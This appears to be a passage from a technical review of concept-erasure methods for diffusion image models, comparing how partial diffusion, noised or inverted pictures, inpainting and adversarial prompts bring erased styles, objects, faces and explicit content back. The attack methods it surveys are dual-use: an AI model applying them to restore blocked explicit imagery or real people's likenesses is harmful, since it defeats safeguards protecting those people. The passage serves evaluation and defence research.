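In 2024, Sharma and colleagues introduced partial diffusion, in which the erased model finishes a picture that the unerased one began. Lu and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with more methods and a simpler measure. The test helps show what an erased model can still do once another model has started the picture. It is less useful as an attack, which is how Sharma's group describes it, because anyone who has the unerased model can use that model to draw the concept directly.

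### Partial diffusion

Sharma and colleagues tested ESD-x, ESD-u and three other erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ablating Concepts trains the model to treat the concept as a broader one, for example to treat the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat as any cat. Safe self-distillation trains the model so that its prediction for the concept's name matches its prediction without a prompt. SafeGen changes the model's self-attention layers to block sexual images whatever the prompt.

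Every generation took 100 steps at a guidance scale of 7.5. The unerased model's share of the steps, the ratio $\psi$, was 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. The lowest value amounts to a tenth of a step, which the published algorithm rounds down to zero, so at that setting the erased model probably ran all 100 steps. For reference, the researchers also generated pictures with each model alone. Each set contained 200 images.

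At a ratio of 0.25, the ESD-x model finished pictures in Van Gogh's style, and a model from which Ablating Concepts had erased the style of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski finished pictures in that style. After 25 of 100 steps, the picture supplies only about 6 percent of the latent's variance. The palette and large shapes could have come from the unerased model, but fine brushwork could hardly have, because that model's estimate of the picture was still blurred. The published evidence for these two styles at this ratio is sample images, with no separate rating of palette and brushwork, so it doesn't show how much of either style the erased model added.

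### Two scores that point in conflicting directions

For a numerical result, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned three standard image networks (ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) to tell the unerased model's pictures from the erased model's. Their Concept Confidence Score (CCS) uses the probability $P(O\mid p_i)$ that a network assigns to a jointly produced picture $p_i$ being the work of the original, unerased model:

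$$\mathrm{CCS}_{\text{retain}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N P(O\mid p_i),\qquad \mathrm{CCS}_{\text{forget}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl(1-P(O\mid p_i)\bigr).$$

The Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) uses the network's internal features $f$ instead. It takes the cosine between the features of $p_i$ and those of a picture by the unerased model, $o_i$, or by the erased model, $u_i$, and passes it through an arctangent:

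$$\mathrm{CRS}_{\text{retain}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\cos\bigl(f(p_i),f(o_i)\bigr)\right),$$

$$\mathrm{CRS}_{\text{forget}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\cos\bigl(f(p_i),f(u_i)\bigr).$$

In the tables, the "forget" scores are for prompts about the erased concept, and the "retain" scores are for prompts that the edit should not affect.

The equation makes $\mathrm{CCS}_{\text{forget}}$ high when the networks attribute the pictures to the erased model, which would mean that the concept did not return. Sharma and colleagues interpreted the score that way in the first version of their paper. In the later version they kept the equation but wrote that a low value indicates effective erasure, and the arrows in their tables match this reading. They therefore describe a score of 0.98 for the *Star Wars* robot R2D2 as very poor erasure, although by the equation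 it would be almost perfect.

The retrieval score for R2D2 is 0.04 with ResNet-18, so the finished pictures hardly resembled the erased model's own. That score would be hard to reconcile with a 98 percent probability that the pictures came from the erased model. The column headed $\mathrm{CCS}_{\text{forget}}$ therefore probably lists the average of $P(O\mid p_i)$, which is $\mathrm{CCS}_{\text{retain}}$ in the equations.

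| Erased concept and prompt | Method | Confidence score for forgetting | Retrieval score for forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh: *The Bedroom in Arles* | ESD | 0.65, 0.58, 0.72 | 0.03, 0.12, 0.37 |
| Van Gogh: *Starry Night* | ESD | 0.38, 0.18, 0.40 | 0.03, 0.12, 0.30 |
| Greg Rutkowski: a dragon in his style | Ablating Concepts | 0.39, 0.35, 0.42 | 0.01, 0.06, 0.10 |
| R2D2 | Ablating Concepts | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.04, 0.18, 0.27 |

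(Each cell gives the values for ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order.)

On this reading, the networks attributed R2D2 almost entirely to the unerased model and Van Gogh's bedroom somewhat more to the unerased model than to the erased one. But they leaned towards the erased model for *Starry Night* and the Rutkowski dragon, which is odd given the sample images at a ratio of 0.25. This may be because the scored set, as the paper defines it, mixes pictures made at different ratios. The unerased model runs 15 steps or fewer in half of the eight settings, so a style could return reliably from 25 steps onwards and still have an average score below 0.5.

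The retrieval score $\mathrm{CRS}_{\text{forget}}$ cannot exceed 0.5, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and the arctangent of 1 is $\pi/4$. A finished picture identical to the erased model's own would score 0.5, which a reader who expects a scale up to 1 could mistake for a middling result. The score also depends heavily on the choice of network. For the same prompt and the same erasure, the three retrieval scores for *The Bedroom in Arles* correspond to cosines of about 0.05, 0.19 and 0.66.

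For retained concepts, the printed formula is reversed, giving $\mathrm{CRS}_{\text{retain}}$ its lowest value, 0.5, when the pictures match the unerased model's. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless treat high values as good and cite one of 0.99 as a sign that the edit left other concepts largely undisturbed. By the formula, 0.99 means a cosine of about 0.02, or almost no resemblance. Their goal of making $\mathrm{CCS}_{\text{retain}}$ as high as possible is also doubtful. If an edit left a concept untouched, the two models' pictures of it would be alike and no network could tell them apart, so the ideal score would be near 0.5.

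Even where the direction is clear, a picture that the networks classify as the unerased model's may not contain the concept. The networks learned whatever distinguishes the two models' pictures, including composition and colour, and the unerased model's first steps determine much of the composition.

Sharma and colleagues argue that the usual measures, the CLIP score and the Kernel Inception Distance, miss what their own scores detect. For R2D2, the CLIP score is 22.50 for the unerased model and 22.60 for the erased one. But by their description, they computed these measures on pictures that each model drew alone, which cannot show what happens when the erased model takes over from the unerased one. Lu and colleagues computed the CLIP score on the pictures the erased model had finished, and it rises with the number of steps the unerased model ran first. After erasure with STEREO, the score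 averages 19.6 with a text prompt alone, 23.9 when the unerased model has run 5 of 50 steps, and 27.8 when it has run 10.

The results for nudity conflict. In a figure caption, Sharma and colleagues describe nudity as successfully forgotten under safe self-distillation, but in their table the same method fails, with confidence scores from 0.54 to 0.99 across five prompts. Elsewhere they write that it worked at some handover points and not at others, which may explain the conflict. Given these problems, their sample images are better evidence than their scores. Deng and colleagues later used a revised form of the scores on noised pictures.

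### Seven methods at two handover points

Lu and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by using a classifier to check whether the finished picture showed the concept. They applied all seven methods described at the start to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their 13 concepts were ten kinds of object (airliner, cassette player, chainsaw, church, English springer spaniel, French horn, garbage truck, golf ball, parachute and tench, a freshwater fish) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The whole study, including several other tests, generated more than 100,000 images. For the completion test, the unerased model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the erased model finished the picture under the original prompt.

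| Erasure method | Recognised after 5 steps | Recognised after 10 steps | CLIP score after 5 steps | CLIP score after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unerased model) | 78.0% | 78.0% | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 27.7 | 29.6 |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.9 | 27.5 |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 23.9 | 27.8 |
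| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 23.8 | 24.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 24.0 | 24.5 |

After five steps, the picture makes up only about 1.4 percent of the latent's variance. Yet the classifier recognised the concept in more than 40 percent of the pictures that the UCE-erased model finished.

RECE lowers the completion rates only moderately compared with UCE, which is consistent with both methods changing the same key and value matrices. STEREO's rate is close to that of gradient ascent when the handover comes after five steps, but not after ten, when STEREO's rate is more than six times its five-step rate. Two handover points are too few to show where its rate would level off.

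The two measures do not always agree. After ten steps, STEREO has a slightly higher CLIP score than ESD-u but a much lower recognition rate. RECE's recognition rate rises by nearly nine percentage points between the two handover points, but its CLIP score is 28.82 at both. One of those two scores may be a copying error.

The prompt complicates comparisons between methods. Given the word "church", a UCE model finishes the picture almost as if it had no prompt, whereas an ESD model steers away from churches, and classifier-free guidance amplifies that steering. An ideal ESD-x edit with $\eta = 1$ and a guidance scale of 7.5 would replace the usual guided prediction with

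$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) - 7.5\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)].$$

Such a model would steer the partly generated image away from a church at each remaining step. This steering, rather than a greater loss of knowledge, could explain why ESD-x's rates are slightly lower than UCE's. The slow rise under ESD-u is also ambiguous, because ESD-u may have weakened the denoiser's ability to draw the concept or may only steer more strongly. Repeating the test with an empty prompt after the handover would separate these effects.

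### From recognition rates to a share of recovery

The formula for surviving knowledge, $(E-N)/(U-N)$, would make these percentages easier to interpret, but it needs the rate $N$ of a model that never learned the concept, and the study has none. The erased model's rate with the text prompt alone, $E_0$, can stand in for it. The share of the possible improvement that the half-finished picture brings is then

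$$\frac{E-E_0}{U-E_0}.$$

UCE's text-only rate is about 4.5 percent, so the unerased model leads it by $78.0-4.5=73.5$ points. UCE recovers $(42.7-4.5)/73.5$, or about 52 percent, of that margin after five steps and $(62.1-4.5)/73.5$, or about 78 percent, after ten. STEREO, whose text-only rate is zero, recovers 4 percent after five steps and 27 percent after ten. Gradient ascent recovers at most about 1 and 4 percent, whatever its text-only rate.

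The text-only rate corrects for concepts the erased model can still generate from the prompt alone, but not for those a model could produce by completing the half-finished picture without knowing the concept. Suppose, for illustration, that a model never trained on the concept reached 30 percent after ten steps. UCE's share would then be $(62.1-30)/(78.0-30)$, or 67 percent. If that model reached 60 percent instead, UCE's share would be 12 percent.

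The normalisation may also underestimate how much of the margin UCE recovers, because the unerased model has a working prompt for the remaining 40 or 45 steps and the UCE model in effect does not. Part of the gap between them may therefore come from the missing prompt. A fairer upper baseline would be an unerased model that finishes its own picture with an empty prompt. If that baseline's rate after ten steps were 65 percent instead of 78.0, UCE would have recovered about 95 percent of the margin.

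Of the published results, those for gradient ascent come closest to serving as a lower baseline. Models edited this way start from the same kind of half-finished picture and show the concept in 1.1 or 3.2 percent of cases, so the unerased model's few steps do not make every denoiser that takes over produce the concept. But gradient ascent trains a model to do badly on pictures of the concept, which is different from never having learned it. The edited model may turn a tall grey shape into something else, where a model never trained on the concept would at least have drawn a tower. Its rate could therefore be well below the baseline.

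The desert-rose experiment by Sharma and colleagues provides another hint. The copy fine-tuned without desert roses could draw them only when it took over after about 55 percent of the steps, and earlier handovers produced more abstract pictures. The later study hands over after 10 and 20 percent. If churches and golf balls behaved like desert roses, a model without the concept would rarely complete them after such early handovers, and most of UCE's 42.7 and 62.1 percent would be recovery of the erased concept. If the copy still had some knowledge of desert roses, the point would be stronger, since a model with none would have needed an even later handover. But the comparison covers only one flower, and the fine-tuning may have reduced the range of things the copy could draw.

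Erased models can also produce the concept without a supplied image. Lu and colleagues prompted them with the concept's name and added fresh noise after each denoising step, which lets sampling depart further from its usual path. With the normal amount of noise for such samplers, the classifier recognised the concept in 18.3 percent of pictures after UCE, 20.6 percent after ESD-x and 13.8 percent after ESD-u. The models had no picture to copy, so the concept must have come from their weights. With more noise, the rates were 21.9, 30.7 and 27.7 percent, but the researchers kept the picture with the highest CLIP score from several attempts, and making several attempts raises the rate even without the extra noise.

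The sampler affects the normalisation too. If 18.3 percent were the right text-only rate for UCE, its shares would fall from 52 and 78 percent to about 41 and 73 percent. The choice of sampler changes the exact shares but not the conclusion that UCE models can still draw these concepts.

### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Lu and colleagues interpret their results through their distinction between avoidance and removal, which they also describe as destruction. An ideal denoiser makes the difference precise. Its noise prediction follows the gradient of the log-probability of the latent, and Bayes' rule splits the prediction for a prompt into two parts:

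$$\epsilon(z_t,c) = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) - \sigma_t\nabla_{z_t}\log p(c\mid z_t).$$

The prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)$, depends on how probable different pictures are in general. The gradient term moves the latent towards pictures that match the prompt, and classifier-free guidance multiplies this term. An edit that works by avoidance changes the gradient term, so the word "church" no longer leads to churches, but pictures of churches remain as probable as before when there is no prompt. An edit that works by destruction makes pictures of churches less probable in general, which changes the prediction without a prompt.

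The completion test should distinguish avoidance from destruction because the unerased model has already started the picture, which is the step that avoidance blocks. Once the latent suggests a church, a model that only avoids churches can finish it without guidance, while one for which churches have become improbable should turn the shape into something else. UCE and ESD-x fit avoidance well, and gradient ascent fits destruction.

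Lu and colleagues looked for the same division in the pictures that replace an erased concept. They generated 25 images per concept at increasing strengths of each edit, and measured how far the images' average CLIP vector was from that of the unerased model's pictures. Under gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew steadily and the pictures tended to settle on one nearby alternative. Under ESD-x and ESD-u, the pictures changed more abruptly, then changed little as the edit grew stronger, and the replacements were varied, much like pictures made without a prompt. This is weaker evidence than the completion test, because an edit that redirects "Van Gogh" to one fixed substitute would also produce consistent replacements without removing what the model had learned about Van Gogh. Lu's group acknowledges that avoidance can have this effect.

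STEREO does not fit neatly into either category. Text-based searches and added noise rarely bring back the concepts it erases, but having the unerased model run the first ten steps often does. STEREO may steer thoroughly away from the concept at the noisiest steps, where a picture takes its overall form, but leave much of the later denoising intact. Models edited with task vectors resist completion, but they can still fill in recognisable parts of masked pictures. Because of such differences, the terms avoidance and destruction better describe what an edit does at a given noise level and with a given prompt than a method as a whole. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods work mainly by avoidance, which fairly describes four of the seven methods in the completion test.

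### Robustness and damage to other concepts

Gradient ascent resists completion best, but it also impairs the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts. The next table compares the recognition rates for unrelated concepts with the rates at which three other tests brought erased concepts back. Textual Inversion trains a new text vector on pictures of the concept until the erased model reproduces them, and UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an adversarial prompt. The column for extra noise gives the best of several attempts.

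| Erasure method | Erased concept with Textual Inversion | Erased concept with UnlearnDiffAtk | Erased concept with extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
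| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The four methods that allow the most completion keep unrelated concepts above 70 percent, while the three that resist it best fall to about 60 percent or lower. Lu and colleagues suggest that a destructive edit changes the probabilities of pictures so much that it also distorts neighbouring concepts. If so, some of the resistance could simply be the result of damage to the model.

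However, damage cannot explain most of gradient ascent's resistance to completion. If the unerased model's rate of 78.0 percent also holds for the unrelated concepts, gradient ascent preserves about two thirds of the model's ability to draw them. The same proportional loss would leave a completion rate of about 52 percent, but the measured rates are 1.1 and 3.2 percent. Damage alone does not guarantee resistance either. STEREO damages unrelated concepts almost as much as gradient ascent, yet after ten steps its models show the erased concept nearly seven times as often.

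Which test brings the concept back most often depends on the erasure method. For UCE, Textual Inversion succeeds more often than completion after ten steps by the unerased model (71.2 against 62.1 percent). For STEREO, completion succeeds more often, at 21.2 percent, against 6.3 percent for Textual Inversion and 3.7 percent for UnlearnDiffAtk. A developer who had tested STEREO only with adversarial text would have missed most of the regeneration that occurred with completion.

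These figures come from one version of each method, and the strength of an edit is adjustable. Gradient ascent with fewer updates, for example, would presumably do less damage but also erase less. To find how much damage a given level of resistance requires, researchers would have to measure completion and performance on unrelated concepts at several strengths of each edit, then compare methods at equal damage.

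## Experiments that add noise to a finished picture of the concept

Image-to-image translation, unlike partial diffusion, needs only the erased model and a picture, such as any photograph of a golf ball, so it is closer to how people use these systems. However, there have been few controlled tests of it. The most extensive one uses a single denoising strength, and no published study appears to have tested an erased model on finished pictures at a range of strengths.

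### An audit at a single noise level

Deng and colleagues published this test in October 2026 alongside a new erasure method. For each concept, they had the unerased model generate 50 pictures from a prompt naming it. They encoded each picture, added noise up to a ratio of 0.6, and had the erased model denoise the result under an empty prompt. On SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to versions 1.4 and 1.5), the picture then accounts for about 16 percent of the noised latent's variance. They repeated the denoising at guidance scales of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and averaged the scores. The empty prompt avoids a complication of the completion tests, in which the output was steered away from the concept's name.

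The comparison covers ESD, UCE, RECE, STEREO and four other existing methods: SPM and MACE, which attach small modules to the model; Sculpting Memory, which fine-tunes selected weights; and AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts. The erased concepts were ten kinds of object, the styles of five painters (Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Monet) and explicit content.

The researchers' own method, AVCE, edits both the self-attention layers, which process the picture, and the cross-attention layers, which receive the text. It first searches for text vectors that are far from the concept's name but still bring the concept back, and combines them into one representative vector. A closed-form edit similar to UCE's then makes cross-attention treat that vector like an empty prompt. To locate the concept in self-attention, the method runs the denoiser on the same noisy latent with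 and without the concept's name. For each layer, it averages the image features at the positions where the name changes the output, which gives a vector $v$. For a single concept, each key and value matrix $W$ in self-attention becomes $W(I+\kappa vv^\top)^{-1}$. This divides the component of each feature along $v$ by $1+\kappa\|v\|^2$ and leaves the component at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Finally, 500 steps of fine-tuning alternate between cross-attention and self-attention.

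| Model and concepts | Retrieval score, existing methods | Retrieval score, AVCE | Confidence score, existing methods | Confidence score, AVCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, objects | 0.14–0.26 | 0.82 | 0.62–0.85 | 0.18 |
| SDXL, styles | 0.14–0.24 | 0.85 | 0.60–0.83 | 0.15 |
| SDXL, explicit content | 0.11–0.22 | 0.79 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.21 |
| Flux, objects | 0.18–0.31 | 0.67 | 0.63–0.76 | 0.29 |
| Flux, explicit content | 0.17–0.30 | 0.77 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.22 |

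Deng and colleagues treat a high retrieval score and a low confidence score as signs of thorough erasure. They conclude that existing methods, including those built to resist adversarial prompts, leave the concept in the model's internal representations. The ranges for SDXL objects omit UCE and RECE because erasing ten objects with either method ruined the model.

For objects, however, most of the existing methods had hardly erased anything. With ordinary text prompts, the classifier still recognised the erased objects in 64 to 78 percent of pictures from the six usable SDXL models, compared with 87 percent for the unerased model and 8 percent for AVCE. On Flux, the rate was 76 to 86 percent with the existing methods and 89 percent without erasure. A model that still draws a golf ball when asked for one will also restore a noised picture of one, so these results don't show whether blocking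 a concept in text prompts also blocks its restoration from a picture. The results for styles have the same problem. The average CLIP score for the erased painters was 31.5 before erasure and still between 29.4 and 30.8 after the existing methods, while AVCE lowered it to 24.4.

Erasing explicit content from SDXL is a fairer test. The existing methods reduced automatic detections on a standard set of prompts from 694 to between 236 and 491, and AVCE reduced them to 77. The best support for the researchers' argument is a separate comparison in which they erased only the golf ball from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The robust methods blocked adversarial text in that comparison but still did poorly in the audit.

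### What the scores could mean

Deng and colleagues define the retrieval score as the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the output and the reference picture. By this definition, AVCE's score of 0.82 would mean that its outputs resemble the erased concept more than any other method's do, but they conclude the opposite. The original formulas from Sharma and colleagues do not fit the numbers either. Those formulas give at most 0.5 for erased concepts and at least 0.5 for retained ones, but the reported scores are 0.82 for erased concepts and 0.14 for retained ones.

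The simplest explanation is that the tables list one minus the cosine similarity. For SDXL objects, the existing methods' outputs would then have a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.86 with the reference pictures, and AVCE's outputs would have 0.18. But 0.18 would be oddly low, because even two unrelated photographs usually have a CLIP cosine similarity well above that.

The confidence score at least has a clear direction, since it rises with a classifier's confidence that the output shows the concept as the model drew it before erasure. AVCE's scores are far lower than the others. But the tables give neither score for the unerased model. If that model also scored 0.85 on SDXL objects, ESD's 0.85 would mean the edit had no measurable effect on this task. The tables also lack a score for a model that never learned the concept, so the audit can't be used to tell how much of the 0.85 comes from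 copying.

Averaging over six guidance scales may add nothing, because with an empty prompt the bracket in the guidance formula is zero and every scale gives the same picture from the same noise. But in the widely used Diffusers library, SDXL by default replaces a missing negative prompt with a vector of zeros, which differs from the encoding of an empty text. The bracket is then no longer zero, and raising the scale amplifies a difference unrelated to the concept. One openly released version of Flux takes the guidance scale as an input to the network, so the scale could affect its output too. Deng and colleagues publish only the averages, so readers cannot tell whether varying the scale changed the results.

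A strength of 0.6 also hides less of the picture on SDXL than on earlier models. SDXL normally makes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so an object filling a given share of the frame covers four times as many latent positions as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the invented golf ball from the earlier illustration grows with the frame, the evidence for its faint dimples rises from about 6:1 to about 1,000:1, and the evidence for the ball itself exceeds $10^{30}$:1. On Flux, the same rough calculation puts the evidence for the dimples in the millions to 1, before any adjustment to its noise schedule. A model that had never learned about golf balls would return a white ball in either case, and on Flux it would usually return the dimples too. Much of the similarity between the existing methods' outputs and the reference pictures could therefore come from copying.

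This makes AVCE's results harder to interpret as a simple loss of knowledge. A model without the concept should still return a white ball on grass, whose CLIP vector would be close to the reference picture's. If AVCE's outputs really have a cosine similarity of only 0.18, they have lost the ball and probably the lawn. The edit would then be making the denoiser change pictures that a model never trained on golf balls would copy, though a developer may want that.

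The result could also reflect damage to the model. AVCE's ordinary text-to-image quality is close to STEREO's, which is evidence against a general collapse, but the researchers didn't run the audit on noised pictures of unrelated objects.

### Random noise or calculated noise

The source of the noise affects how much of the original picture can be recovered. Plain image-to-image translation adds random noise in one step, but Deng and colleagues write that they used the DDIM sampler with 50 steps both to add noise and to remove it. They may therefore have used DDIM inversion, which runs the sampler backwards. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise in the latent and the sampler adds more of it, until the latent reaches the chosen noise level. If the same model then denoises the latent with the same prompt, it roughly recovers the original picture.

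The noise was more likely random than produced by inversion, because the paper describes injecting noise and common DDIM software has a function that does this directly. If the noise came from inversion, the existing methods would almost automatically produce images similar to the reference pictures.

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used the erased model to invert pictures of ten kinds of object and animal, then denoised the results with an empty prompt. A detector found the concept in 92.9 percent of cases for ESD, 94.9 percent for UCE and 94.4 percent for Receler, a method trained against adversarial prompts. When the unerased model did the inversion, the rates were 57.3, 95.2 and 79.0 percent, so ESD's high rate depended heavily on using the same model for inversion and denoising.

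A variant called DDPM inversion makes copying almost certain. It starts from a series of noised copies of the picture, $z_1,\dots,z_T$, and calculates the noise that would take the sampler from each copy to the next cleaner one:

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{z_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(z_t)}{\tau_t}.$$

Here $\mu_\theta(z_t)$ is the sampler's next latent before it adds fresh noise, and $\tau_t$ is the amount of noise it then adds. During reconstruction, the sampler reuses the stored noise and computes $\mu_\theta(z_t)+\tau_t\epsilon_t$, which equals $z_{t-1}$ whatever the denoiser predicted. Even an untrained network could reproduce the picture this way, as long as the same network was used to calculate the stored noise. Plain image-to-image translation uses random noise, which doesn't guarantee that the picture will be recovered, so it is the better test of what an erased model retains.

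### Training the denoiser on noised pictures

AVCE's published results don't separate the effect of the self-attention edit from that of the rest of the method. The fine-tuning mostly brings the model's predictions for the concept's name closer to its predictions for an empty prompt. None of the training terms sets a new target for a noised picture of the concept under an empty prompt, which is the case the audit tests. Any improvement on the audit must therefore come from the closed-form shrinking of self-attention or from side effects of the fine-tuning.

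Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, train for this case directly. They pair each picture $A$ of the concept with an edited counterpart $B$ that keeps the scene but lacks the concept. For Van Gogh's style, the counterpart is a realistic version of the same scene. They add noise to $A$ and train the denoiser to predict whatever noise would leave $B$ after removal. In the notation used earlier, that target is

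$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t-\alpha_t B}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}_t}\,(A-B).$$

The denoiser must therefore predict the real noise plus a scaled version of the difference between the painting and its realistic counterpart. Training uses this target with both the original prompt and an empty one. Another training term keeps the model's predictions for noised copies of $B$ close to those of the unerased model.

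The formula also shows that this requires much more than forgetting. The squared size of the added term is $\mathrm{SNR}_t\|A-B\|^2$, which is more than a hundred times larger at a strength of 0.25 than at 0.9. Training therefore puts the most weight on lightly noised pictures, where even a model that had never seen a Van Gogh would reproduce the brushstrokes. If the training succeeds, the model learns to recognise the style and paint over it, which requires some representation of the style.

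Xiang and colleagues' experiments on Van Gogh's style suggest which parts of the method matter. They measured recovery with an inversion attack that uses no text. Training only under the original prompt left the style recoverable in most cases, while training only under the empty prompt nearly eliminated recovery. Changing just the key and value matrices of cross-attention, as UCE does, left the style recoverable in almost half of cases. Editing self-attention alone stopped the attack, which supports Deng and colleagues' decision to edit it. But editing all of cross-attention, including its query and output matrices, worked almost as well. The query and output matrices process image features, so what matters may be whether the edited weights act on the picture or the text, rather than whether they belong to self-attention or cross-attention.

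Of the seven attacks in the main evaluation, six search for text and one uses inversion. None adds random noise to new pictures of the concept, even though the method trains on that operation. Repeating Deng and colleagues' audit on a VisualErase model at several noise strengths would show whether the model repaints unfamiliar Van Gogh paintings, and at what strength it begins to copy them.

### Supplied pictures without optimisation

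*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about optimised attacks, but it also tested ten erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an ordinary picture as input. The tests used one reference picture per concept, either alone or with the original prompt, and classifiers checked the outputs for the concept.

| Erased concept | Prompt alone | Picture alone | Prompt and picture |
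|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 59.6% | 0% | 37.2% |
| Church | 26.4% | 15.2% | 34.6% |
| Parachute | 19.0% | 83.2% | 69.2% |

(Each figure is an average over the ten methods.)

A supplied picture does not restore every concept. For Van Gogh, the picture alone failed with all ten methods, and adding the picture to the prompt made the style appear less often. A lightly noised painting would normally come back as a copy, so either the process removed the style or the classifier would not have recognised it even in the reference picture. The classifier may also account for part of the low rate for churches. It chooses among the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which include monasteries, palaces and castles, so it could give a recognisable church another label.

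The parachute results look more like copying. With the picture alone, nine of the ten methods had rates between 84 and 96 percent, although their rates with the prompt alone varied from 2 to 88 percent. A parachute is usually a large, simple shape that contrasts strongly with the sky, so it should survive a lot of noise. The tenth method reached only 20 percent, which suggests that an edit can interfere with the picture itself. Adding the prompt lowered the average from 83.2 to 69.2 percent, as expected if some edits steer the model away from the word "parachute". But Liu and colleagues' table has no results for the unerased model, and one picture per concept is too few to show how parachutes fare in general.

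Another test paired the prompt with a noised picture. The average rates were 26.2 percent for Van Gogh, 13.6 percent for churches and 15.4 percent for parachutes, all lower than with the prompt alone. The paper describes this input as a noised image in one place and as randomly initialised in another, so the picture may have contained no trace of the concept.

### Erased faces

No good test of plain noised pictures of erased people appears to exist. Das, Singh and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* They generated 50 pictures of each of six public figures with SDXL and passed them through versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited with UCE, MACE or Moderator, a method based on task vectors. They included the unerased model for comparison and repeated the experiment five times.

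The output faces were almost unchanged from the inputs. An automatic celebrity detector identified the right person in more than 80 percent of outputs for every method. The average LPIPS, a perceptual distance on which 0 means identical, between input and output was 0.13 to 0.20 for the unerased model, depending on the person, and 0.09 to 0.17 for the erased ones. For R2D2 and Grumpy Cat, the average was 0.03 for every model.

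Das and colleagues conclude that the edits don't erase the concepts, because a model that had erased a person would never output that person's face. But their pipeline uses DDPM inversion, which returns the supplied picture regardless of what the denoiser has learned. A model that had never seen a given politician should reproduce the face just as well, so the result cannot show that knowledge of the face survived. The result still matters in practice, because a company that runs an editing service may need to keep certain faces out of its outputs wherever they come from, and erasing a name from the generator's weights does not achieve this.

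In a small experiment in the same study, Das and colleagues used random noise to remove likenesses. They applied SDEdit to pictures of the same six people, with a generic prompt for an anonymous person. The average CLIP score between the output and the person's name fell from 23–26 to 11–17, although nothing had been erased from the model. Noise and a competing prompt can therefore remove a likeness that the model can still generate, so a test on faces needs the unerased model as a comparison.

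Xiang and colleagues tested erasure methods on one celebrity and found that theirs largely prevented an inversion attack from restoring the face, whereas earlier methods did not. The attack calculates its starting noise from a picture, so this result doesn't show how much of the face would return from random noise.

Controlled tests are easier with faces than with golf balls or churches, because it is hard to obtain a model that never learned what a church looks like, but every generator lacks specific knowledge of nearly everyone alive. Noised pictures of consenting volunteers who are not in the training data would show how well a model preserves a face it never learned. If an erased model preserved a celebrity's face no better than a volunteer's at the same strength, copying would be enough to explain the result. If it consistently preserved the celebrity's face better, that would suggest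 the edit had not removed all knowledge of that face.

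## Experiments that mask part of a picture of the concept

Masking removes one region of a picture completely and leaves the rest clear, whereas noise degrades the whole picture. A model with the concept of a church erased may therefore be given a church's doors and roof and have to fill in the tower. Lu and colleagues ran the main published test of this kind. Its results are harder to interpret than those of their completion test because so much of the concept stays visible.

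### A square hole in the middle

Lu and colleagues used 512 by 512 pixel pictures of their 13 concepts, generated by the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4. They masked a central square of 225 by 225 pixels, about 19 percent of the area, and had each erased model fill it. According to their project page, the concepts returned under the original prompt, so a model with churches erased apparently still received the word "church". They computed the CLIP score on the filled square alone so that the surroundings would not inflate it. They seem to have run the classifier on the whole picture.

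An earlier workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, describes the same test with five of the seven methods.

| Erasure method | CLIP score in the hole, 2025 paper | CLIP score in the hole, workshop paper | CLIP score with the prompt alone | Whole picture recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unerased model) | 29.5 | 30.2 | not given | 77.7% |
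| UCE | 26.9 | 26.9 | 22.4 | 69.1% |
| ESD-x | 26.8 | 26.8 | 21.1 | 69.1% |
| RECE | 26.3 | not tested | 21.2 | 68.2% |
| Task vector | 25.9 | 24.8 | 23.1 | 66.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 61.7% |
| ESD-u | 23.9 | 25.9 | 20.9 | 68.5% |
| STEREO | 22.7 | not tested | 19.6 | 63.8% |

(The last two columns come from the 2025 paper.)

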